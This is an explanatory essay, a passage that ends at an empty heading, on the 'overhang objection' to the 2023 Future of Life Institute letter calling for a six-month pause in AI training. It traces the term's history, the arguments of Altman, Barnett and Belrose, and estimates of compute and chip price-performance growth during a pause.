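# The overhang objection in the 2023 debates over a six-month AI pause

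## The six-month pause letter and what an overhang is

The overhang objection is an argument against pausing the development of advanced AI. It holds that chips would keep improving during a pause, so developers could build much stronger systems soon after it ended, and that a sudden rise in AI capabilities is more dangerous than steady progress. An overhang is the gap between existing AI capabilities and those developers could quickly reach if they chose to and were allowed to. Some people who made the objection also feared advanced AI and shared the aim of those who wanted a pause, but disagreed that a pause would serve it.

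In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter is the best-known target of the overhang argument, which predates 2023.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. The letter's 31,810 signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk.

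The signatories called on all laboratories to pause immediately, "for at least 6 months", the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They did not say how to measure power, whether by computation or by test scores. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If laboratories could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the signatories did not explain how anyone would verify compliance.

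Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write and adopt shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The protocols would be strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Research on existing models could continue, and the signatories wanted more of it to focus on making them accurate, interpretable and robust. Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators, liability for harm, watermarking, public money for safety research and tracking of large pools of computing power.

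The letter asked for a pause of at least six months and contained no rule for how training would resume afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter described it as a request to "temporarily pause", which gave readers some reason to expect a halt followed by a restart. The signatories asked for oversight of computing power but not for slower production or improvement of chips, and the overhang objection starts from that omission.

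### Compute, hardware and algorithms

Developers train a model by running a very large calculation over its data. The total number of arithmetic operations in that calculation is the model's training compute, and the unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario from 2025, gives GPT-4's training compute as about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To see roughly how a number of that size comes about, take 25,000 chips, each capable of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and run them at a third of that speed for about three months (the figures are only illustrative):

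25,000 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × ⅓ × (8 × 10⁶ seconds) = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A developer can raise total compute by buying more chips, running them for longer, or waiting for better ones. As hardware improves, the same money buys more computation each year. In one version of Moore's law, a rule of thumb for this trend, computing power per dollar doubles about every 18 months. At that rate, a fixed budget buys 2^(6/18), or about 1.26, times as much compute after six months and about 100 times as much after ten years. The size of any overhang from cheaper hardware therefore depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. Chips that laboratories kept buying during the pause would add to the overhang.

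Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. Forecasters often multiply physical compute by the efficiency of the methods to get effective compute, so doubling both quadruples it. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* compares AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do. Its best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times more effective compute. That is about thirteen doublings, while six months of Moore's law provides a third of a doubling.

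A pause on large training runs would not obviously stop work on algorithms, since researchers can test many ideas on small models. People who raise the overhang objection mostly discuss hardware, but better algorithms could also accumulate unused during a pause.

### The objection as four premises

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Hardware improves during the pause. Chips become faster or cheaper, or laboratories acquire more of them.
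2. The pause ends quickly, with the whole restriction lifting at about the same time.
3. Developers can use the new hardware at once, in training runs much larger than those from before the pause.
4. A jump in capabilities is worse than steady progress, by enough to outweigh whatever the pause achieved.

The conclusion depends on all of them. If chip production also stopped, or if the limit on training rose in small steps, there would be little or no jump. How far laboratories could catch up is a separate dispute. Answers range from full catch-up, where progress leaps to where it would have been without a pause, to plain resumption, where it continues at the old rate from where it stopped. Someone could also expect a jump, think jumps are bad, and still favour the pause because the extra months were worth more.

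The fear of a jump depends on the idea of takeoff, the period in which AI capabilities rise to and beyond the human level. A fast takeoff is rapid or discontinuous and leaves little time to notice and correct problems, while a slow takeoff is gradual. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post from the first half of 2023, lists several reasons to prefer a slow takeoff. Society gets time to respond and to coordinate once the danger is plain, and capabilities are less likely to overshoot the safety measures in place. Researchers also hope to use each generation of models to help align the next, or make it pursue the goals its developers intend, and this works better when the next generation is only a little stronger. The post links a pause directly to overhang: "A moratorium on large training runs directly translates to a larger compute overhang."

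One reader of the post disputed the premise about hardware. The reader argued that chip manufacturing depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so chip factories may be easier to coordinate than software, and a few participants could slow hardware progress for everyone. On that view, whether the stock of better chips keeps growing is partly a policy choice.

### Where the term came from

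Before it was applied to pauses, "overhang" referred to a surplus of computing power. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes a hypothetical "computing overhang", in which computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find. By the time somebody found them, there would be enormous amounts of cheap computing power to run the resulting AI. Copies could spread across the world's machines until AIs outnumbered people, each perhaps thinking thousands or millions of times faster than a human.

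Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote that article, developed the idea in the book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, under the name "hardware overhang". There it is one ingredient in a model of what happens after the first human-level AI. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, sets out the central equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

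Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance, because a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. In Bostrom's scheme a fast takeoff from human level to superintelligence lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

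Bostrom concluded that faster hardware progress is, on balance, probably bad. As *Superintelligence 27* summarises the relevant chapter, more hardware progress means a larger overhang and a faster intelligence explosion, with less opportunity to respond and a better chance for small, less careful projects. The natural remedy would be to slow hardware progress. Later opponents of a pause instead took that progress as given and saw the danger in holding back the use of the chips.

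*Hardware overhang* (2018), a short reference entry from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, kept the older meaning of the term, in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software arrives. A participant in the *Superintelligence* reading group had already questioned this idea, arguing that if extra hardware was cheap and useful, developers would more plausibly have used it, along with every other easy source of improvement, before they reached human-level AI. Another participant answered that the ability to exploit a resource might appear suddenly, but that suddenness would itself need explaining. This particular doubt does not apply to a pause, because developers would leave hardware out of large training runs to comply with the rules.

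Training a model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it. If a laboratory trains a model on 25,000 chips and each copy needs ten (again an illustration), it can run 2,500 copies on the same machines the day training finishes. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point against the argument for speed. It says that if computing power is the bottleneck in building AI, an overhang of hardware for running it appears whenever a training run ends. That can happen with or without a pause. A pause might increase the number of copies, but the overhang that matters in the pause debate is how much larger the next training run could be than the last one.

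By early 2023 people were using the word for both of these and for several other things. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) reported that there was no agreed definition and recommended either avoiding the term or defining it at each use. When Stein-Perlman, a researcher at AI Impacts, asked some friends what it meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thought this concept was useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so a claim about hardware is meaningful only relative to a level of algorithmic progress. For anyone who insisted on a standard definition, Stein-Perlman's best candidate was that a compute overhang exists "to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up". An overhang in this sense depends on how much compute a laboratory uses and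 how much it could use if it wanted, not on the world's total stock of chips.

One reader's reply listed seven uses of the term, including the chance that "a couple hackers in a garage" make a breakthrough, how quickly developers reduce the compute a new system needs, and the likelihood that controls on compute would have any effect. Another reader proposed distinguishing between overhangs before and after the arrival of AGI. A pre-AGI overhang exists if somebody could find an algorithm that reaches AGI before training runs reach their attainable maximum. A post-AGI overhang is the additional intelligence that the same compute could produce once AI-aided research improves the first AGI's design. This account follows Stein-Perlman's definition, which differs slightly from both and fits the pause objection best.

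### OpenAI's statement of February 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the main statement of the argument before the letter in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023. He argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because people and institutions can see what is happening and adapt while the stakes are fairly low. He mentioned the overhang only in a note, which is included in the copy on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. There he combined short or long timelines (the time until AGI) with slow or fast takeoff, and reported that many at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". His reasons for wanting AGI sooner were that developers would find it easier to coordinate and that takeoff would probably be slower because there would be "less of a compute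 overhang".

Altman's disagreement with the pause letter was about when to slow down. His statement says that coordination among developers to slow at "critical junctures" will likely be important, and that at some point the most advanced efforts may need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models. The pause letter quoted that last passage a month later and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

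*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* is an attempt by two outsiders to spell out the note's very compressed argument. They had no contact with OpenAI's leadership and did not fully accept the argument. They granted that long timelines with a slow takeoff would be even better if both were possible, but argued that a slow takeoff was more likely with short timelines. In 2023 only a handful of laboratories worked at the frontier, all of them Western and most of them willing to acknowledge the risk, and training took so much compute that everyone could tell who was doing it. Waiting might bring more competitors and a larger stock of unused hardware. If time during takeoff is also more valuable for safety work than time before it, giving up some months early to gain months later can be worthwhile.

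### Objections on LessWrong

Much of the reaction on LessWrong concerned Altman's sincerity. One commenter suspected "a post-hoc rationalization" of what Altman wanted to do anyway. The commenter argued that short timelines can help coordination only when developers are trying to coordinate, and that the release of ChatGPT had shortened timelines while making the race worse. Another defended OpenAI by pointing to the company's own account that it had delayed GPT-4's release to avoid speeding others up. Later, when Altman was raising money for chip manufacture, a third commenter asked why someone worried about a compute overhang would want more chips. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responded to the statement by imagining ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat.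 These suspicions are reasonable, but they affect how far to trust OpenAI and not whether the argument about hardware is right.

Others disputed the assumption that gradual progress makes alignment solvable. One wrote that ordinary engineering might not solve alignment even with access to earlier systems, and that an AGI could enter a fast takeoff for internal reasons that nobody understands. If so, using up spare hardware early would add little safety. Several participants in the thread thought such a takeoff very unlikely, one of them estimating the chance at 1–5%, and the disagreement remained unresolved.

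The most careful defence came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had reviewed a draft of the statement. A commenter who was unsure about Altman's reasoning quoted him. If moving faster loses one year now and gives back half a year later, the trade breaks even when later years are worth twice as much. Christiano thought most of the safety work then under way was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe, which favours the trade. But he also judged that faster progress had probably turned from helpful to harmful around GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of GPT-4. A reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* reached the same ratio for a pause, which would gain six months now and lose three later if algorithms matter about as much as Moore's law. In both cases, the answer depends on whether a month during takeoff is worth more than two months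 today, which nobody in these threads could measure.

The objection closest to the later pause debate was about what the note meant. A commenter observed that with very short timelines, AGI arrives while laboratories still have plenty of room to scale up their training runs, and asked whether that isn't when the compute overhang is largest. Another replied that Altman probably had delay in mind. If work on AGI stopped for ten years, computers would improve so much that AGI built afterward might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first commenter accepted the logic but asked for clearer wording, because "ten-year timelines" could mean either that researchers keep working and need ten years to finish, or that they pause for ten years and then build AGI almost immediately. Altman's sentence about short timelines does not distinguish between the two.

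## March to August 2023: the objection enters the public argument

When the Future of Life Institute released its letter, specialists were already worrying that slower AI work might make progress less smooth. Katja Grace of AI Impacts had collected people's reasons for not slowing AI down in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Some had told Grace that faster work on capabilities makes progress smoother, and that smoothness matters more for safety than how long that progress takes. Others thought that speeding up now might force later progress to be slower. The long list also included an arms race with other countries and the difficulty of coordinating the whole world, and Grace wanted to argue with most of it.

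### Matthew Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who worked on AI forecasting, gave the clearest statement of the overhang objection to the letter itself in two Twitter threads. In April 2023, a reader called Lizka shared the threads on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site used by many people concerned about AI risk. Lizka was commenting on *Is it time for a pause?* (2023), an essay by Kelsey Piper, a journalist who had her own doubts about the letter.

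Barnett's argument began with work on algorithms, which the signatories did not propose to pause. When the pause ended, developers could apply several months of algorithmic improvements to a large training run all at once. Barnett called this a hardware overhang, although the improvement was mostly in software. One reader who summarised the argument was puzzled that Barnett had not mentioned improvements in chips, since they seemed to strengthen it.

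Barnett's longer thread was about bans in general. He wrote that if governments ever lifted one, "large actors will be able to immediately train larger runs than ever before", and that a longer ban would mean a larger jump. After such a jump, safety measures might have to work on the first try.

Some people had told Barnett that governments could keep the ban indefinitely or lift it slowly. He agreed this was possible in theory but thought it very risky. A global war might lead the United States to drop the restrictions in order to develop powerful AI quickly. Fear of the jump would also give people a reason to keep extending the ban, and each extension would make the eventual jump bigger. This step connects a six-month pause to much longer ones, but it is a political prediction that hardware trends can't settle. Barnett later added that progress after even a slow lifting would be less gradual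 than if there had never been a moratorium. He said justifying this would probably take a mathematical model, which he did not supply.

Barnett had other objections to a pause that did not depend on the overhang argument. He thought a pause would shrink OpenAI's lead, and that a developer with a clear lead could more easily slow down as it neared dangerous AI. Closer competition would tempt companies to cut corners. He also thought society might tolerate only a limited amount of delay, which would be better used later.

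One reader of Piper's essay thought Barnett was right about the six-month proposal and was surprised that so many effective altruists supported it. Another thought fiercer competition would do enough harm to outweigh the benefits of a six-month pause, but hoped the letter would help people agree on the problem, and ended up unsure. A third said the pause mattered much less than making AI safety a respectable subject for politicians and journalists. Grace, who was leaning towards signing, replied to Barnett point by point.

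Piper described a different way a pause could end in a jump. If OpenAI could not train GPT-5 for six months, other laboratories might rush to train models the size of GPT-4. OpenAI would then be under more pressure to get ahead again, and might start an even larger training run than it had planned. This jump would come from OpenAI's lost lead time, so it could happen even if chips did not improve.

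### A specialists' objection

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, usually known as Zvi, surveyed the reactions within days. Zvi's *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* sorts the objections into reasonable and less reasonable ones, and hardware overhang is among seven in the reasonable group. The others were:

- regulation has a poor record;
- enforcing a pause through governments would be oppressive;
- nobody could meet the letter's standard of proof;
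- AGI is far off, or language models do not lead to it;
- a pause would cost OpenAI its lead;
- the letter mixed up present harms with the risk of extinction.

Zvi thought overhang was worth considering in the longer term but did not apply enough to a six-month pause "to be worth worrying about". He thought the concern would be real if a pause lasted much longer before someone ended it, and he saw no easy answer. He added that the alternative was still a race at full speed.

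The critics with the largest audiences mostly made arguments that were not about overhang. In Zvi's account, the economist Tyler Cowen led the opposition, warning about failed regulation, losing to China and temporary programmes that become permanent. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said that laboratories would never agree to a pause without government involvement, which he said would be bad. The economist Robin Hanson saw little risk from AGI. Barnett is the only named critic whose overhang argument Zvi answers.

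The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending the year at OpenAI, asked the signatories four questions in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. He asked whether the same reasoning would have stopped the printing press, why the pause should last six months, how anyone would know when to resume, and how people who had mocked GPT as unimpressive could now call it dangerous. None of these questions is about overhang, though the one about resuming comes close because the objection depends on how a pause ends. One of the first commenters said that a moratorium in the United States would give China a six-month head start. Another, Henry Kautz, predicted that the pause would last longer than six months and would wreck research funding in the West while China kept going. A third did not want to lose a tool that he estimated made him ten times more productive.

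On LessWrong, commenters in the main thread, *FLI open letter*, complained about false signatures, the letter's wording and its reliance on government. News coverage was largely about who had signed and who would not agree to pause. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Sundar Pichai was not ready to pause. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* covered criticism from researchers cited in the letter, who wanted more attention to the harms of existing systems.

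Sam Altman had appealed to overhang in OpenAI's February statement, but he made different points in his best-known reply to the letter, at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 13 April. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him as saying that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", and he added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. According to Business Insider, Altman agreed with parts of the letter's thrust and said that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between the end of training and release. Musto (2023) of Fox News quoted him predicting that the era of "giant, giant models" would end and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. If he believed this, he had less reason to fear that a pause would hold back larger and larger training runs.

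The Future of Life Institute replied to critics on 31 March but did not answer the overhang objection. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) covered hype, present harms and other countries catching up. The institute said that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and could have made much the same argument about overhang. But it also said the wider governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and did not explain what laboratories should do in the meantime. It suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation, the design Barnett had criticised for leaving algorithms free to improve.

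Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that he had never expected an immediate pause and was delighted by the public discussion and the Senate hearings. The overhang objection does not apply to a letter that prompts discussion without a pause, unless the discussion leads to a real pause later.

So in the spring of 2023, mainly specialists raised this objection. Only people who took the danger of advanced AI seriously had reason to worry about how abruptly it would arrive, and many of the letter's public critics didn't take that danger seriously.

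### What six months amounts to

Grace had noticed that discussions of AI risk tend to treat any force above zero as if it were unlimited, when real effects "often come down to actual finite quantities". The overhang from a six-month pause is easy to estimate, but the estimate depends on which trend one extends.

If computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the gain over half a year is

2^(0.5/2.5) = 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15

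A laboratory with a fixed budget could therefore use about 15% more compute in its first run after the pause. But training compute was growing much faster than that, mainly because developers were also spending more. If it doubles every six months, developers forgo one doubling during the pause.

Published trends are slightly lower than that. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a LessWrong post from the weeks after GPT-4's release, puts the growth of the largest training runs at 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) a year. *Slowdown After 2028*, a later analysis, compares the hardware that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with a site planned for 2026 and finds a roughly 160-fold increase over four years.

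| What grows | Growth per year | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar, doubling every 2.5 years | 1.32 times | 1.15 times |
| Compute per dollar, doubling every 2 years | 1.41 times | 1.19 times |
| Largest training runs, at 0.5 OOMs a year | 3.16 times | 1.78 times |
| Frontier training hardware, as in *Slowdown After 2028* | 3.55 times | 1.88 times |
| Training compute, doubling every 6 months | 4 times | 2 times |

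The choice matters because the 15% is extra capacity that arrives without extra spending, while most of the growth in the factor of two (2 ÷ 1.15, or about 1.74) comes from larger budgets and longer runs. Laboratories that kept ordering chips and building data centres during the pause could start a run twice as large on the day it ended. Those that held off would have only the 15% at first and would need time to expand.

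In April 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman estimated that the compute for a large language model's final training run cost around $40 million, while a big technology company was worth roughly $1 trillion. One reader concluded that a very large overhang already existed and that ordinary growth in spending would shrink it. A respondent accepted part of this but pointed out that a company cannot simply spend $1 billion on compute. On this view, a short pause would add slightly to the overhang as chips improved, and would otherwise delay the point at which laboratories used up the existing overhang.

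Even a doubling is small next to the usual step between generations of models. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the models that followed GPT-4 in 2024, such as GPT-4.5, possibly took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 15 times as much as GPT-4, or nearly four doublings. Six months of growth at the fastest rate in the table gives one doubling, and better chips alone give a fifth of one. Better algorithms would increase both figures, as Barnett argued, but they would have to improve extraordinarily fast for six months of progress to produce a jump unlike those between earlier generations.

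Barnett's own example was a much larger jump, of six orders of magnitude. He wrote that companies could not then scale up their training runs that much in a short time, and that a ban might change this. At 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, a gap of that size takes 12 years to build up, and from price-performance improvements alone it takes about 50. The worry therefore concerns long bans, and in September Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* applied it to pauses of ten and twenty years.

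Many critics also said that a six-month pause would change little, because laboratories needed about that long to prepare their next big training run anyway. Piper thought that OpenAI might be the only laboratory able to train anything larger than GPT-4 within six months, and Altman said that OpenAI was not doing so. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reported that this was still true in June. Zvi expected laboratories to use the pause to gather data, improve their techniques and refine existing models. GPT-5 would then arrive six months late with almost six months of extra progress in it, as a sort of "GPT-5.2". That would be close to full catch-up, which Zvi considered harmless at that scale.

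It is hard to argue both that the pause would have little effect and that it would create an overhang. If no laboratory was ready to start a larger training run, the pause would delay almost nothing and leave almost no overhang when it ended. A pause that stopped a run would carry more risk of overhang, but it would also provide more time.

### Capping growth instead of halting it

Some people who wanted to slow AI looked for a rule that would not end all at once. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposes that humanity keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 to 2050. At that limit, training runs would grow by a factor of about 1.58 (10^0.2) each year, doubling every 18 months and growing 100-fold every decade. The proposal was modeled on the 2°C climate target, a single number that people could support for different reasons while they argued about policy.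 Training runs would grow 100,000-fold in 10 years at the existing rate, and in 25 years under the target.

The limit starts from 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, so for any later year it is

maximum FLOP = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022))

GPT-4, at an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was far above this line and would not have been allowed until March 2029. The cap would have acted as a moratorium on stronger models for about six years, then allowed steady growth. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* also suggests a way to account for better algorithms. If a new method cuts the compute needed for a given score to a tenth, regulators would multiply the compute of any model that uses it by ten. That closes the gap Barnett saw in a plain ban on large runs, if someone can measure the improvement.

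One commenter replied that the limit should rise slightly faster than Moore's law, since otherwise there would be "a constant large compute overhang". The commenter argued that AI training was moving from a tiny share of the world's computing to a much larger one. Training compute grows at the same speed as computing in general before and after this transition, but faster during it. A cap that only kept pace with chips would stop the transition partway, and somebody who ignored the rules could quite easily build a system well beyond everyone else's. Having no cap would remove the overhang, but developers might rush into dangerous capabilities. The commenter preferred a cap that slowed growth but still closed the gap over time.

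Another participant pointed out that the proposal already met this condition, because the cap doubles every 18 months and the doubling time under Moore's law is two years. The commenter agreed. But in 2023 the cap would have stood at about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eighteenth of GPT-4's training compute. If a laboratory kept spending the same amount as on GPT-4 and price-performance doubled every 2.5 years, the cap would not catch up with the compute that money could buy until about 2039. If price-performance doubled every two years, it would not catch up until about 2048. The overhang would shrink in the meantime, but growing budgets would make it last longer.

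A third participant was willing to accept an overhang, arguing that the compute needed for transformative AI might not be far above existing levels and that stopping defectors from exploiting it looked easier than solving alignment in a hurry. This moves the dispute from hardware to enforcement. Others doubted that countries and companies without a GPT-4-level model would accept a limit below that level until 2029. The reply was that starting the limit from the date of an agreement would give anyone who wanted a looser limit a reason to stall.

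Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI: Foundations*, published in April 2023, gives the objection a smaller role, as one of 22 considerations for judging any attempt to slow AI. The first is that slower AI progress would be good. Another is how quickly laboratories could scale up their largest training runs. Making rapid scaling easier later counts against a policy but does not decide the matter by itself. A limit on training compute could have this effect if a government reversed it or developers evaded it, and Stein-Perlman noted that persuading laboratories to spend less now might make them increase spending faster afterwards. Other considerations include whether a policy slows the more careful laboratories most, whether it brings more competitors to the frontier, and whether it adds time near the end, when Stein-Perlman expected time to be most valuable.

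## September 2023: Nora Belrose's argument that a pause would backfire

Stein-Perlman was also one of eleven people who agreed to debate a pause on the EA Forum in September 2023. Ben West, the organiser, announced the debate on 8 September in *Debate series* (2023). West thought the open letter was unlikely to stop any training runs, but it had drawn attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. West did not expect the participants to agree but hoped they would at least clarify the options.

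Nora Belrose's post against pausing drew the most comments. Barnett had written mostly about algorithms that accumulate during a pause, while Belrose's argument centred on chips and included figures for them.

### The debate week

West loosely based the format on Cato Unbound, an online magazine that publishes one lead essay a month and invites other writers to criticise it and then answer each other. The forum's version opened with three posts on one day, then ran one a day from different authors. Participants commented on each other's posts, and any forum user could join in.

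The participants included Barnett (then at the research organisation Epoch AI), the pause advocate Holly Elmore, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. A university professor and a researcher at a major AI laboratory took part anonymously. All wrote as individuals, not for their employers. Scott Alexander summed up the debate in October in *Pause For Thought* (2023).

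The opening posts appeared on 16 September. David Manheim described what a pause would include and how countries might achieve it, and Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy set out specific policies. Belrose, who led work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) at the research group EleutherAI, contributed *AI pause will likely backfire*. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* page lists 167 comments on Belrose's post, 15 on Larsen's and 10 on Manheim's.

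### Feedback loops and sudden jumps

Belrose argued that a pause would raise the risk of catastrophe in at least three ways: by making alignment research worse, by making a fast takeoff more likely, and by pushing AI development underground and into countries with looser rules. The overhang objection is the second of these, but it depends on an idea behind the first.

Belrose based her argument on the feedback loop. Almost nobody gets a complex system right on the first try, so engineers test it, correct it and test again. Belrose thought alignment researchers needed the same loop, and that a pause would break it by confining them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which they could already align "pretty well". As evidence, she pointed to the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked on theory, and in her view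 they produced little of use and several misleading ideas. She expected a pause to bring on another such "winter".

This is one historical case, and it may have other explanations. Chris Leong, commenting on *AI pause will likely backfire*, pointed out that very few people had worked on alignment in those years. Greg Colbourn thought GPT-4 alone offered enough material for hundreds of PhD theses, or about five years of experiments. A reader called Larks saw a "capabilities overhang" of a different kind, in which existing models had advanced faster than the research on them, and thought this would keep alignment researchers busy for six months or so. Belrose told Leong that she didn't literally expect a return to pure theory, only considerably worse research. Her worry is more convincing for a ten-year pause, when researchers might run out of things to learn from one generation of models,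 than for a six-month pause.

A sudden jump in capabilities would also break the loop. People would have little time to correct the new system, and it might outmatch them even if they had help from every AI system they trusted. Belrose placed "almost all the catastrophic misalignment risk" in fast takeoffs, and thought even a somewhat discontinuous rise in capabilities was significantly riskier than a smooth one.

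Belrose cited Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who argue that people may get only one chance to build safe AGI. Rafael Harth objected that she dismissed their views elsewhere in the essay, and that both expect a discontinuous takeoff by default. The second objection matters more for her argument because, even if jumps in AI capabilities are dangerous, as Soares and Yudkowsky believe, avoiding a pause does little to prevent a jump if one is coming anyway.

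Experiments could not show how much worse a jump would be, because the relevant systems did not exist. Stein-Perlman was more pessimistic than Belrose about alignment but more hopeful that current research would help with powerful models, and would have accepted a small overhang to gain a moderate amount of extra time.

### Whether progress is gradual by default

Belrose's argument that a pause would spoil gradual progress depends on progress being gradual without one. She thought it would be, for two main reasons. First, the capabilities of a neural network follow a power law in training compute, so returns on investment diminish fairly sharply. Second, a re-analysis of "emergent" capabilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow, had found that they develop gradually when researchers use suitable measures.

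Later evidence supports these claims only in part. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, tracks the best models on an index of capabilities. The index rose by 6 points a year for ordinary language models. It has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So the pace more than doubled without any pause, although the rise has been steady since.

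The power law also causes trouble for the next step of the argument. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model's error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Then

16^(−0.05) ≈ 0.87 and 256^(−0.05) ≈ 0.76

so 16 times as much compute reduces the error by 13%, and 256 times as much reduces it by 24%. If returns diminish that sharply, even a large stock of unused compute buys a modest improvement. Belrose could answer that a small fall in error can make a big difference to what a model is able to do. That may well be true, but then a smooth curve for error is weak evidence that dangerous abilities will arrive smoothly.

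### Sixteen times in ten years

Belrose distinguished between the pause that advocates would ideally design and the one that governments would probably adopt. She expected the second to leave out hardware research, because graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, also have many uses in consumer electronics, business and science. The open letter and the main proposal of PauseAI, a campaign group, also left it out, though Belrose acknowledged that PauseAI thought hardware restrictions might become necessary. Colbourn thought governments could manage without a ban on chip research for some years by making the few large manufacturers build detection and remote shut-off into their products.

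Better chips would keep making existing models stronger even during the pause. Language models do better when they can try many ideas, compare them and check their own work, and cheaper computation makes this more affordable. Stein-Perlman replied that people could use these gains as they came, so the gains probably wouldn't create a big overhang. The gains that build up are those that laboratories could use only in the training runs a pause forbids.

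To estimate those, Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had from 2006 to 2021. Ten years contain four doublings and twenty years contain eight:

2^(10/2.5) = 2⁴ = 16

2^(20/2.5) = 2⁸ = 256

If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately apply the whole improvement to training. Belrose expected a "rapid and fairly discontinuous" rise in capabilities, and possibly a fast takeoff.

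The 2.5-year figure is well supported as a description of the past. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and finds a doubling time of 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). But Epoch AI explicitly made no projection, while Belrose extended the trend by up to twenty years. Over such a long period, the choice of trend makes a large difference. The GPUs most common in machine learning research improved faster than the average, and the best-value GPUs of each month improved more slowly. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, a newer analysis weighted by what buyers spent, finds growth of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025.

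| Trend in computing power per dollar | After 6 months | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-value GPUs, doubling every 2.95 years | 1.12 times | 10 times | 110 times |
| Belrose's rate, doubling every 2.5 years | 1.15 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| GPUs used in machine learning, doubling every 2.07 years | 1.18 times | 28 times | 810 times |
| AI chips bought from 2023 to 2025, growing 49% a year | 1.22 times | 54 times | 2,900 times |

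If recent growth continued, Belrose's figures for long pauses would be much too low. Over the six months proposed in the letter, every trend gives a gain of 12% to 22%. Chips improve in spurts, so a pause that short might also fall in a slow or a fast period. Price-performance grew by only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Six months of the slow period would have added about 3%, and six months of the fast one about 40%.

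Even the ten-year figure is less dramatic compared with the ordinary growth of training runs. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, it grows 16-fold in about 1.7 years and 256-fold in about 3.4. Counting only hardware prices, a ten-year pause would end in a jump about as large as the one from GPT-4 to its 2024 successors, which was possibly 15-fold.

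That comparison is somewhat unfair to Belrose, because her numbers cover only chip prices. After ten years, laboratories might also have much larger budgets and better algorithms, which would add to the jump. But she did not estimate either, so the figures of 16 and 256 alone are not enough to show that the end of a pause would be more abrupt than normal progress.

### Lifting a pause slowly

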